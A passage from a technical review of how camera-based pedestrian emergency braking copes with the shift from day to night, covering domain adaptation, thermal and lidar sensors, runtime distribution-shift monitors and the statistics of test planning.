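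The full method also shrinks the night images given to the student, so a large pedestrian with a confident label becomes an example of a small one. It scored 46.4 overall and 54.4 for pedestrians, slightly better than a detector trained on labelled night images (46.2 and 52.1). It scored 9.1 for small objects, up from 4.8 with the basic method.

*2PCNet*'s lead over the night-trained detector disappears under a stricter measure that requires boxes to fit more closely. *2PCNet* scored 23.5 and the night-trained detector 23.9, while the day-trained detector scored 22.1 and one trained with images from a translator called ForkGAN scored 22.9. This is probably because *2PCNet* doesn't use the positions of the teacher's boxes when it trains on night images, since the confidence scores measure whether the class is right, not whether the box fits. Loosely fitting boxes are a drawback for braking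 because they give poor distance estimates.

Lavoie and colleagues avoided the feedback between student and teacher by using a separate, much larger teacher. They started with DINOv2, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. They kept its weights fixed and trained an added detection component on daytime images. The resulting detector labelled all the target images before the student trained on them, so the student's mistakes could not affect the labels.

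On ACDC's night images, the student scored 36.4, close to the 37.2 reached with human labels. Adaptive Teacher, a method with an averaged teacher, scored 29.5. The student's lead was smaller for pedestrians, at 39.5 against 35.6, and the test had only 106 images. On a much larger test of adaptation from clear days to clear nights in BDD100K, the student scored 44.1 and Adaptive Teacher 34.9. These figures can't be compared with those for *2PCNet* because it used different images and a different network.

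Even with a better teacher, pedestrians who score below the threshold, again 0.8, still get no label. Average scores can hide such losses. In *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), an adapted detector averaged 30.2 on ACDC's night images, while Grounding DINO, a large pretrained detector used without adaptation, averaged 27.9. But for people, the adapted detector scored 33.2 and Grounding DINO scored 42.3, so Grounding DINO might be the better choice for pedestrian AEB despite its lower average.

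### Networks that depend less on brightness

A network can also have some resistance to lighting changes built in, without any night images. The layer that Lengyel and colleagues designed, which divides each edge by the local brightness, comes from a physical model of reflection. For a matte surface, the light E that reaches the camera is the illumination e multiplied by the surface's reflectivity R. The relative change in brightness across the image is then

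(change in E) / E = (change in e) / e + (change in R) / R

If the illumination is even, the first term on the right is zero, and only the change in the surface remains. Suppose a coat reflects 5 percent of the light and the wall behind it reflects 10 percent. Their brightness might be 500 and 1,000 by day, and 5 and 10 at night. The difference falls from 500 to 5, but the ratio stays the same.

The layer assumes even illumination, which headlamps don't provide. At the boundary of the beam, e changes sharply, so the layer produces an edge where there may be no object. The layer also discards colour, and simply adding the colour image back as a second input made the results worse. It also has to blur the image to suppress noise, which can erase small details.

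Even so, the layer helped a network that assigns every pixel to a class, such as road or person. The network's score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. It rose from 34.1 to 41.6 percent on 50 night-time street images and from 30.6 to 34.5 percent on a second set. The best method that also trained on night images scored 49.4 and 42.5 percent. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) has since reached 59.3 percent on the first set, but it used both unlabelled night images and a stronger network, so the results don't show how much the night images contributed.

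Large pretrained models may acquire a similar resistance from the variety of their training images. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the style of driving scenes to conditions such as heavy snow and dusk while leaving the layout almost unchanged. One driving network's overall score fell by 10.1 percent, but by only 1.0 percent when its image-processing layers were replaced with DINOv3 and DINOv3's weights were kept fixed. In a separate comparison with a smaller DINOv3, the score fell by 2.2 percent with fixed weights and 7.5 percent when training on driving data updated them. Further training can therefore reduce a pretrained model's robustness.

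None of the ten styles depicted night, and repainting an image doesn't reproduce the loss of information in real darkness. Pretraining isn't always an advantage either. In *U-SEG* (2026), DINOv2 did worse than the much older ResNet-50 after training on Cityscapes street images, despite repeated attempts to improve it. On a more varied collection, a small version of DINOv2 clearly outperformed ResNet-50, so the paper attributes the earlier result to the lack of variety in the street images.

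### What training cannot recover

Better training can help a model make fuller use of what is in the image, but it can't restore information that the sensor didn't record.

Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes sends 1.2 photons to each pixel on average, and the background sends 1.0. The difference is 0.2, but the photon noise in one pixel is about 1. Averaging over n pixels gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

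0.2 × √n

A car needs 57 m to stop from 100 km/h. At that distance, a person covers about 270 pixels in the camera assumed earlier, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.3. Noise alone reaches that level at about one position in 2,000, and a detector searches many thousands of positions. Combining four frames doubles the ratio to 6.6, but at 20 frames a second the car travels 4.2 m between the first frame and the fourth.

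Brightening an image before detection doesn't add information either, but it can make faint details easier for the detector to use. The benefit depends on the detector. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that brightening raised one detector's night score from 0.612 to 0.679 but lowered another's from 0.590 to 0.582. At dusk, it lowered the scores of RT-DETR, YOLOv12n and YOLOv8n by 0.14 to 0.16 each. An adaptive version reduced the dusk losses to 0.073 or less, but lowered a fourth detector's night score by 0.141. The test objects were road anomalies, not pedestrians.

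### Other sensors and more light

Additional equipment can supply some of the missing information, but each option has its own gaps.

| Equipment | What it provides in the dark | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, from radio echoes | Most of an object's shape; people return weak echoes |
| Lidar | Distances to many separate points, from reflected laser pulses | Colour and fine detail, especially far away |
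| Thermal camera | An image of the heat that people and objects give off | Direct distance measurements; people about as warm as their surroundings |
| Better headlamps | More light for the existing camera | People outside the beam |

Radar alone isn't enough, as the radar-only Volkswagen's weak daytime results in IIHS's tests showed. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are 10 cm apart at 57 m, so about 85 of them hit a person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide. That is enough to show an upright object of the right size, but software still has to tell a person from a post or a bush. Evidence about braking is limited. In *Improving Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking*, Naikal (2021) compared a system from the lidar maker Velodyne at night with only one camera-and-radar system, which is a poor guide to the cars now on sale because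 it dates from 2021 and is a single example.

Thermal cameras have the best recent track results. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes how VSI Labs tested several production cars from 2024 and a research car with a thermal camera. All the cars passed the daytime tests, but only the research car passed every night test. According to *Thermal imaging helps vehicle makers comply with U.S. standards* (2024), three of the production cars failed two or more night tests.

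Teledyne FLIR makes the camera and took part in the tests, so it has an interest in the result. The research car may also have had different brakes and braking rules from the production cars. Testing the same car with its thermal camera switched on and off would isolate the camera's contribution. A car can pass such tests without a thermal camera, since one of five cars in NHTSA's 2023 trials passed them all with the usual sensors.

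Thermal cameras have practical drawbacks too. The trade journalist Wheeler lists high cost and difficult calibration as problems with existing ones. He describes a system from Owl Autonomous Imaging that records wavelengths from 8 to 14 micrometres, so it needs no visible light, and uses a neural network to estimate distance. Its camera has a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. With a 50-degree field of view, a person at 57 m would be about 20 pixels high, compared with 30 in the ordinary camera assumed earlier.

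A thermal camera also introduces its own distribution shift. *TC-PDM* (2024) took a detector trained on ordinary daytime images and tested it on night scenes containing cars. The detector scored about the same on infrared images (43.8) as on visible ones (43.3) when its bounding boxes could fit loosely, but worse on infrared when they had to fit closely (21.7 against 27.7). Taking full advantage of a thermal camera would require labelled thermal images.

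Carmakers have shown little interest in night vision, according to TechInsights' *Low-Light Pedestrian AEB, But Only One Night Vision A Possibility, TriEye SEDAR* (2025). They prefer to pair an ordinary camera with a sensor that measures distance and speed, usually radar. TriEye's SEDAR combines short-wave infrared images with distance measurement, so it could in principle supply both shape and range in the dark.

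Better lighting works with the camera already in the car, and Kidd and Spivey's high-beam trials are direct evidence that it can improve braking. But doubling the range takes four times the light, and drivers can't use high beams when they would dazzle oncoming traffic. More light also may not help with reflective clothing, because it makes the reflective strips brighter too. A detector that doesn't recognise a person from a pattern of bright strips would still have to be trained on images of people wearing them.

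## Can a car detect that it has left its training conditions?

A car can easily detect that it is dark, and many already do so to switch on their headlamps. Detecting that the perception model is about to miss a pedestrian is much harder. Researchers have built runtime monitors for both tasks. These programs check, during driving, whether the perception model's inputs or outputs are still reliable.

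Cai and colleagues built a detector for their simulated braking system that flags conditions outside its training data. Their motivating example is a system that learns from daylight images and then drives at night. They tested the detector with heavier rain, obstacle distances missing from the training data, and a vehicle twice the normal size, but not in the dark.

### From an image to an alarm

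The monitor uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It was trained on 15,920 images, so it should reconstruct similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. Cai and colleagues chose a version that also estimates the obstacle distance and ties the compressed numbers to that estimate, so one network can do both perception and monitoring.

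The monitor compares the original image with the reconstruction. A simple average of the errors would count every pixel equally, so a badly reconstructed tree could raise an alarm even if it had no effect on the distance estimate. To avoid this, the monitor uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how much each pixel contributed to the estimate. It then gives the relevant pixels more weight:

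score = average over all pixels of relevance × (original value − reconstructed value)²

Cai and colleagues judge a new image's score by comparing it with the scores of 3,980 calibration images, which were recorded in the same conditions as the training images but not used for training. The new image's p-value is the share of calibration images that score at least as high.

Suppose there were only ten calibration images, with scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 and 14. If a new image scores 8, two of the ten score at least as high, so its p-value is 2/10 = 0.2, which is not unusual. If only eight of the 3,980 images in the full calibration set scored at least as high as a new image, its p-value would be 8/3,980 = 0.002.

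As long as new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, about 5 percent of them have conformal p-values below 0.05, whatever score the monitor uses. A badly chosen score can make the monitor miss a shift, but it doesn't make low p-values more common in normal conditions.

At 20 images a second, a p-value below 0.05 would turn up about once a second in perfectly normal driving. The monitor therefore needs a way to accumulate evidence. It uses a martingale, which behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The money starts at 1, and each p-value p multiplies it by

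ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how bold the bets are. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. In normal conditions the average factor is exactly 1, so a large fortune is unlikely. Many low p-values make it grow very quickly. Since the best ε depends on the shift, the monitor averages the result over all values of ε.

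The monitor generates ten slightly different reconstructions of each camera image and obtains ten p-values from them. If all ten are 0.01, the martingale reaches about 180 million, and its natural logarithm is 19, compared with −1.6 if all ten are 0.5.

The last step looks for a run of suspicious images. The monitor keeps a running total, adds each image's logarithm minus 4, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 40. An image whose p-values are all 0.01 adds 15, so three in a row trigger the alarm. The algorithm counts each image one cycle late, so the alarm comes 0.15 s after the first unusual image. A car at 60 km/h travels 2.5 m in that time.

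The martingale treats the ten p-values as independent, which is doubtful because they all come from the same camera image. A single odd but harmless image can make all ten low. Successive images also look alike. Engineers therefore can't use the theory to predict how often this monitor will raise a false alarm, and have to measure that in experiments.

### Results in the simulator

The network's distance error averaged 0.06 m in familiar conditions but could exceed 15 m in heavier rain. Cai and colleagues tested the monitor on sets of 50 episodes, each a single approach to an obstacle. These are the results with ten reconstructions per image:

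| Shift | False alarms, all pixels equal | False alarms, weighted by relevance | Shifts missed, all pixels equal | Shifts missed, weighted by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier rain | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| No training examples from 15 to 45 m | not given | not given | 11 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Vehicle of twice the normal size | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The relevance weighting helped most with the missing distances, and it also detected the oversized vehicle sooner. Its false alarms may occur because the vehicle ahead fills much of the image near the end of a normal approach, which makes more pixels relevant and raises the score. If so, false alarms would be most likely when the car is close to an obstacle, where wrongly distrusting the camera is risky.

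Three false alarms in 50 episodes is a rate of 6 percent. At that rate, a driver who comes up behind other vehicles 20 times a day would get more than one false alarm a day. The zeros in the table don't rule out a similar rate, because 50 episodes without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of almost 6 percent.

Cai and colleagues designed the monitor to use the network's output as well as its input, expecting this to help with shifts in the distances. They found no significant improvement over methods that use the input alone.

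The monitor was fast enough for the braking system's 50 ms cycle, with one exception. With ten weighted reconstructions, it took 27 ms on a typical image and never more than 34 ms, but with 20 the slowest image took 54.81 ms. These times are for a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

Nightfall would probably set off this alarm too, since a network trained to reconstruct only daytime scenes should do badly with dark ones. But if an image and its reconstruction both become ten times darker, the squared error falls to a hundredth. Even rough reconstructions of dark images could therefore get normal scores, so the monitor needs a separate test at night.

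### A test with real dusk, in a flight simulator

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, tested a change from day to night with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on clear mornings estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline. As evening came on, the estimates became bad enough for the aircraft to run off the runway.

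The monitor is a small network that receives two images, one from an earlier trip and one from the latest, and predicts which is newer. If conditions haven't changed, no network can be right more than half the time in the long run. Each correct prediction multiplies a martingale by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so the average factor is 1 when the network is right half the time. The alarm sounds when the martingale reaches 100. Because the martingale starts at 1 and can't become negative, Doob's inequality implies that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 if conditions haven't changed.

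Twelve correct guesses in a row bring the martingale to about 95, so the alarm can come no earlier than the thirteenth. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after 14.45 evening images on average, so the network was nearly always right. A conformal martingale computed from the raw images took 161.18 images on average and missed the shift in 34 trials. A version that used features from a pretrained network took 37.44 and missed it once. In 300 trials without a shift, the new monitor raised two false alarms, which is within its 1 percent limit.

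However, Luo and colleagues took each of those images from a different trip, because images from the same trip are too similar to count as separate evidence. The fourteen images therefore represent fourteen trips, and the researchers don't intend the monitor to trigger an intervention during any of them.

A carmaker could collect fourteen images from fourteen cars in moments, but it doesn't need a statistical test to detect nightfall. The method is better suited to slow changes whose timing isn't known in advance, such as ageing lenses or new styles of reflective clothing. Luo and colleagues tested a similarly gradual change on a real robot by adding a white strip to its docking target after every trip. The alarm came at trip 21, and the robot first failed to dock at trip 30.

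### Why darkness is easier to detect than a dangerous error

Recent monitors for driving can recognise night from a single image. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests monitors that use large pretrained vision models to convert each image into features, then estimate how common such features were in the training set. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, the best monitor overall accepted at most 8 percent of night images but about 35 percent of rainy ones.

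This monitor doesn't examine the perception model, so a carmaker can use it even if the supplier keeps the model's internals secret. But it raises the same alarm whether or not the model works well in the dark. Keser and colleagues did find that unfamiliar images tended to cause more errors. A network that labels every pixel scored 43.6 on images of Indian roads, and 49.4 on only the quarter of them most similar to the German training set. A car on an Indian road can't ignore the other three quarters, however.

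*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports an aviation experiment that measured how many good results such a monitor discards. The paper distinguishes three kinds of monitor. The first checks the operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position. The second checks whether the image is unfamiliar, in this experiment using its brightness, colour saturation, edges and a measure of complexity. The third checks inside the perception model for signs of an error.

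They tested the monitors on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. After a mild artificial change in brightness, the model was wrong on 281 of every 1,000 images and right on the other 719:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected (of 281) | Right results rejected (of 719) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image | 238 | 572 |
| Signs of model error | 66 | 85 |
| Both | 248 | 589 |

The first monitor caught most of the errors, but mainly because it rejected most of the images. The second rejected far fewer good results but missed three quarters of the errors. On unaltered images, the three kinds of monitor combined caught about half of the errors and needlessly rejected 31 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

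The absence of an alarm can be just as misleading. With the camera assumed earlier, a pedestrian 57 m away covers only about 0.03 percent of a one-megapixel picture. A model can miss that pedestrian in an otherwise ordinary scene, and a score for the whole image would barely change. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), notes that the familiarity of data does not always indicate whether it is safe.

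Adding night images to the training set also makes a distribution-shift monitor raise fewer alarms at night. If the monitor's calibration images include many night scenes, it will classify darkness as normal. But low light still makes objects harder to detect, and the monitor isn't designed to catch the errors this causes.

### Monitors that predict errors directly

Engineers can instead train a monitor on the perception model's past mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for a model that detects people in everyday photographs. They labelled each photograph by whether the detector had missed anyone, then trained a monitor to predict that label by comparing the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large pretrained vision model. The monitor rejects an image when the two sets of features are inconsistent.

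The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in all the test images and 84.5 percent of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The researchers set the monitor to reject 5 percent of the images in which the detector missed nobody. At the same setting, three standard methods for recognising unfamiliar images raised the share of people found to only about 65 percent. The monitor helped less in rain, snow and fog, where it raised the share from 66.1 to 71.4 percent.

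Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test the monitor on night images or measure how long it takes, and the monitor needs a second large network running alongside the detector. The improvement comes only from setting aside images in which the detector has probably missed somebody. The monitor doesn't find the missed people, so the car still has to respond to anyone who is there.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) gives a better idea of the false alarms to expect on real roads. It describes a monitor for a detector that uses lidar, or laser measurements, instead of camera images. The study counted a frame as an error if the detector missed a road user up to 50 m ahead and no more than 5.5 m to either side. About 15 percent of frames were errors. When the monitor caught 95 percent of them, it also raised false alarms on 76 percent of the good frames.

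In 1,000 frames, that means about 145 correct alarms and 643 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five is correct. A less sensitive setting that catches only half of the errors would give 76 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. The detector's own confidence was misleading as a warning signal. A missed pedestrian has no box, so it has no confidence score, and the crowded scenes where the detector misses people usually contain other objects that it detects with high confidence.

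Combining several frames slightly reduced false alarms, from 82 to 76 percent. One version could also predict errors half a second ahead about as well as it could detect current ones. A car travels 8.3 m in that time at 60 km/h. Yatbaz and colleagues caution that part of this predictive ability may come from errors that persist from one moment to the next.

Two other designs are meant to ignore harmless changes. *WATCH* (2025) uses conformal martingales that adapt to a benign covariate shift and raise an alarm only if the shift is harmful. It can also distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. Any monitor needs some correct answers to detect a pure concept shift, because the images stay the same. A car might get these answers late, for example when radar shows that an obstacle is closer than the camera had estimated. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution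 Scenarios* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts collisions with walls and other vehicles up to five time steps ahead, so an unusual scene matters only if the monitor predicts a crash.

A second sensor offers more direct evidence of a missed pedestrian. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 test car with two different perception models using separate sensors. A monitor reports when their outputs conflict. Another part of the system flagged a person lying in the road as an anomaly, and the engineers used the recording for retraining. These were staged demonstrations, so they provide no error rates. The monitor also can't identify which model is wrong, or detect a pedestrian that both models miss.

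### What the car can do after an alarm

Most studies examine how to raise an alarm but not how the car should respond to it, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. For automatic braking, the right response depends on how much time is left. Darkness lasts for hours, so the car can adjust long before an emergency. A monitor that predicts a missed pedestrian may leave very little time, because at 60 km/h a car covers its required braking distance of 22 m in 1.3 seconds.

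The car could warn the driver, but Ferreira and colleagues consider handing control to a human hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car moving at 60 km/h travels 25 m before braking begins. A message at dusk saying that pedestrian detection is limited would arrive in time, but it would appear every evening, and drivers would soon stop reading it.

Lowering the speed addresses the problem more directly, because it shortens the braking distance. If the car can reliably detect pedestrians from only 25 m in the dark, it can stop within that distance from about 64 km/h, given the delay and deceleration assumed earlier. On an unlit road with a limit of 100 km/h, it would have to slow by more than a third. Adaptive cruise control could enforce this when the driver has switched it on, but few drivers would welcome it. If the car instead braked sharply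 after each alarm, every false alarm would cause a false activation. Ferreira and colleagues give the motorway as an example of a place where emergency braking may itself be unsafe.

A car with radar could rely on it more heavily when the monitor flags the camera as unreliable. This should work best for detecting other vehicles. People return weak radar echoes, so the controller would either miss more pedestrians or have to act on fainter signals that could also come from harmless objects. The radar-only Volkswagen's poor results in IIHS's tests show the risk of missing pedestrians, and the golf cart that braked for obstacles beside its path illustrates the risk of braking unnecessarily.

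The last option is to switch automatic braking off. Hodge and colleagues mention safe fallbacks with reduced performance as a possible response to an alarm, and a braking system that only assists the driver can fall back to doing nothing. This prevents false activations, but a monitor that switched the system off whenever it was dark would have prevented all the automatic braking in AAA's 2025 night tests, in which the cars avoided most of the collisions with a dummy in ordinary clothing. It would also have removed the benefit that Cicchino found on lit roads.

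Switching off makes more sense when the camera provides almost nothing, such as when mud covers the lens. Even then, the car could switch off only the part that depends on the camera and keep braking for vehicles that its radar detects.

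## How should a day-to-night shift be tested before deployment?

A carmaker should test the car in the same scenes by day and at night, changing only the light, and report the two sets of results separately. If the scenes or measures are badly chosen, or there are too few runs, a car that brakes late in the dark can still look safe.

### Planning the runs

The test plan starts with the operating conditions, the stated range of light, weather, road and speed in which the system should work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) gives an unusually complete safety argument for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian AEB system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its stated conditions are a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the headlamps off, a speed of up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The results hold only within those limits, so they don't apply at night.

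Hodge and colleagues distinguish a system's stated operating conditions from the part of them that its model has learned, which is usually smaller. Adding "and at night" to the stated conditions therefore wouldn't make the system ready for the dark. Testers should concentrate on stated conditions that the training images hardly cover, such as unlit country roads.

The next step is to list the factors that could change the result. A modest list might look like this:

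| Factor | Levels to test |
|---|---|
| Ambient light | Daylight, dusk, darkness |
| Headlamps | Low beams, high beams |
| Street lighting at the pedestrian | None, 10 lux, 20 lux |
| Glare | None, oncoming headlamps |
| Clothing | Dark, light, high-visibility vest, reflective strips on the limbs |
| Body size | Adult, child |
| Speed | 40, 60, 80, 100 km/h |
| Road surface | Dry, wet |

These levels give 2,304 combinations, although some are pointless, such as street lighting in full sun. For SMIRK's pedestrian tests, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios by pairwise testing, which includes every pair of levels from different factors at least once. A pairwise plan should catch a failure like the Honda Accord's in AAA's tests, which required only darkness and high-visibility clothing. It could miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as a child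 in reflective clothing at night, so testers have to add combinations like that by hand.

In each matched pair of runs, the dummy, its path, the stretch of road and the car's speed must be the same. Speed needs particular care. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, drove two recent cars towards a stationary dummy car at a Dutch proving ground. In the 12 runs they compared, the car's speed during the approach varied about six times as much before the five failures as before the seven successes. This doesn't prove that unsteady driving caused the failures, but if drivers hold their speed less steadily in the dark, testers could wrongly blame darkness for a difference in results, a problem that a driving robot avoids.

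Day and night runs can't alternate every few minutes, so it helps to repeat both on several dates. Otherwise a cold road or a dirty windscreen may coincide with the night runs. Wet roads need separate treatment because water changes both the image and the grip. A collision on a wet road could mean the car recognised the pedestrian late, stopped slowly, or both.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose a car avoids 98 percent of collisions by day and 60 percent at night, and 90 percent of the test runs are by day. Its average is

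0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94 percent

The car hits four pedestrians in ten after dark, despite its high average score. In 1,000 runs, it would have 18 collisions in the 900 daytime runs and 40 in the 100 night runs, so it would score 94 percent for avoiding collisions. That average also depends on an arbitrary mix of day and night runs. If 77 percent of the runs were in the dark, matching the share of American pedestrian deaths that happen in the dark, the same car would score 69 percent.

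Pooling results can also hide differences between types of collision. In the simulations in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), a braking method missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead. In crossing scenarios, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable cases, or 76 percent. The pooled rate is 95 percent.

The results table should have a separate row for each condition, with the number of runs beside every percentage. Comparison with a night-trained reference model on the same scenes can separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of night scenes.

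### Measures that matter for braking

The useful measures are detection distance, impact speed, collisions and false activations. Detection distance often reveals a problem before the others do. A car that needs 22 m to stop from 60 km/h may recognise a pedestrian at 40 m by day and at 24 m in the dark. It stops in time in both cases, but with only 2 m to spare at night. Outside testers who can't read the car's internal data can use the warning distance instead, as AAA did.

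*A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports separate day and night ranges for detecting a small emergency lamp. The system detected the lamp almost perfectly up to 20 to 30 m by day and up to 40 to 50 m at night, because the lamp stood out more against the dark. Pedestrians have no lamp, so darkness usually shortens the range at which they can be detected. A good night-time range for vehicles with their lights on is therefore no evidence of a good range for pedestrians.

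Impact speed distinguishes a slight collision from a deadly one. SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of 25 simulated scenarios and commanded braking at the first opportunity in all 25. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 m away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. With the delay and deceleration assumed earlier, it should have slowed to about 30 km/h, which suggests a delay after the brake command. A count of collisions would not show this difference in severity, and a detection score would not show that either collision happened.

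Average precision, the usual score for detectors, is a poor substitute for these measures. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the formula:

average precision = sum over thresholds of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

At confidence threshold n, the recall Rₙ is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the precision Pₙ is the share of its detections that are correct. The formula does not include an object's distance or when the detector found it.

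Two detectors can have the same average precision even if only one finds a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at 60 km/h, and the test set contains 24 successive frames taken from 30 m down to 11 m. One detector finds the pedestrian in the first 12 frames and the other in the last 12, and neither makes a false detection. Both have an average precision of 0.5. With a tracker that needs three detections in a row, the early detector confirms the pedestrian at 28 m, and the car can stop in time if it keeps braking after the detector loses the pedestrian. The late detector confirms the pedestrian at 18 m, and the car hits them at about 29 km/h.

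The rule for counting a box as correct can also mislead. Suppose the rear of a 4 m long car is 20 m ahead. Seen from above, a box placed 1 m too near and a box placed 1 m too far overlap the true outline equally, each sharing 3 m of the 5 m that box and outline cover together. Only the box that is too far away makes the following car brake late. *USC* (2022) compares several overlap measures and marks cases in which they fail to reflect safety. Conversely, the rule used by Borg and colleagues counted some boxes around real pedestrians as false detections because the overlap was too small, even though braking for those pedestrians would have been right.

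Testers can calculate how detection errors affect braking. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often it identifies each kind of object correctly or mistakes it for another. The paper combines this matrix with the car's controller to calculate the probability that the car meets a safety requirement, such as behaving correctly around a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The calculation uses a Markov chain, which lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each to the next.

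The same idea works for the tracker in the example above. Its states are zero, one, two or three detections in a row, and a missed frame sends it back to zero. If the pedestrian first becomes detectable at 30 m, a car at 60 km/h has ten frames in which to confirm them before it is too late to stop. The results are these:

| Chance of detection in each frame | Chance of confirming the pedestrian too late |
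|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 50% | 49% |

When the detection rate falls from 90 to 70 percent, late confirmations become 27 times as common. An engineer who pooled day and night in one confusion matrix would miss this increase, so each condition needs its own. The calculation assumes independent frames, so it needs to be checked with a closed-loop test, in which the perception output controls the brakes.

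### How many runs are enough?

A clean record from a few runs is weak evidence. If a car fails at a rate r, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
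| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, so showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Comparisons between conditions need many runs too. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 95 percent of collisions avoided by day to 85 percent at night, a tester needs about 140 runs in each condition. AAA made only 20 in each with the dummy in ordinary clothing. It recorded 18 collisions avoided by day and 12 at night, but a gap at least that large would turn up in about 6 percent of such comparisons even if light made no difference. The warning distances are more convincing, because a measurement in metres contains more information than a pass or a fail.

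Cellina and colleagues met the same limit when they tested for an effect of speed. They analysed 20 AEB runs at up to 70 km/h, four of which ended with the driver having to intervene. Their best estimate was that each extra km/h raised the odds of failure by 3.9 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from a fall of 5.9 percent to a rise of 14.7 percent. For a 20 km/h increase in speed, that interval includes both a fall in the odds to less than a third of their original value and a fifteenfold rise. They rightly warn that their result is not evidence that speed has no effect.

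These calculations also require independent runs, and five repeats of one scene are far from independent evidence of how the car performs on the road. Suppose a car always fails in 10 percent of scenes and never fails in the others. If a tester picks one scene at random and runs it 300 times, there is a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. If the tester instead picks 30 different scenes at random and runs each once, that chance falls to about 4 percent.

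Most real cases lie between these extremes. A standard correction is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m the number of runs per scene, and ρ the correlation between outcomes in the same scene. If 60 scenes with five runs each have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 100, and the upper bound after a clean record is 3 percent instead of 1. Repeats are still useful for finding erratic behaviour, such as the Malibu's two very different responses at almost the same distance, but extra runs are usually better spent on new scenes.

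Even a test on 300 different scenes supports a claim only about the kinds of scene the tester sampled. If all 300 use the same dummy on the same track, the bound doesn't apply to people on other roads.

### Misses against false activations

Tests must include scenes in which the car should keep driving, because a car that braked for everything would pass every pedestrian test. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simple rule for industrial robots that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects, but they consider stopping for every detected object too conservative for a road vehicle. Many of the scenes that require no braking should be at night, when reflective posts, wet asphalt and isolated street lamps create patterns that are rare by day.

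Researchers often neglect scenes in which braking is unnecessary. Akula and colleagues included only three in their golf cart tests. The corridor simulation's campaign with vehicles ahead contained 140,292 avoidable collisions but only 18 cases in which braking was unnecessary. The method braked in four of those 18, or 22 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 48 percent, and the paper describes the sample as thin.

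Long recordings of normal driving can fill this gap, because a tester can count how often the system would have started to brake without letting it act. If there are no false activations in D kilometres, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their rate is about 3/D. Showing that a car has fewer than one false activation per 100,000 km therefore takes about 300,000 km with none. If a tenth of the distance is driven at night, showing the same for night driving takes about 3 million km in total.

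SMIRK illustrates how reducing false detections can increase misses. Borg and colleagues judged false braking to be especially hard to control, since the driver can't counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed. They therefore added an anomaly filter, which rejects a detection if the image around it doesn't resemble the training data. These are its effects for pedestrians and other objects within 80 m:

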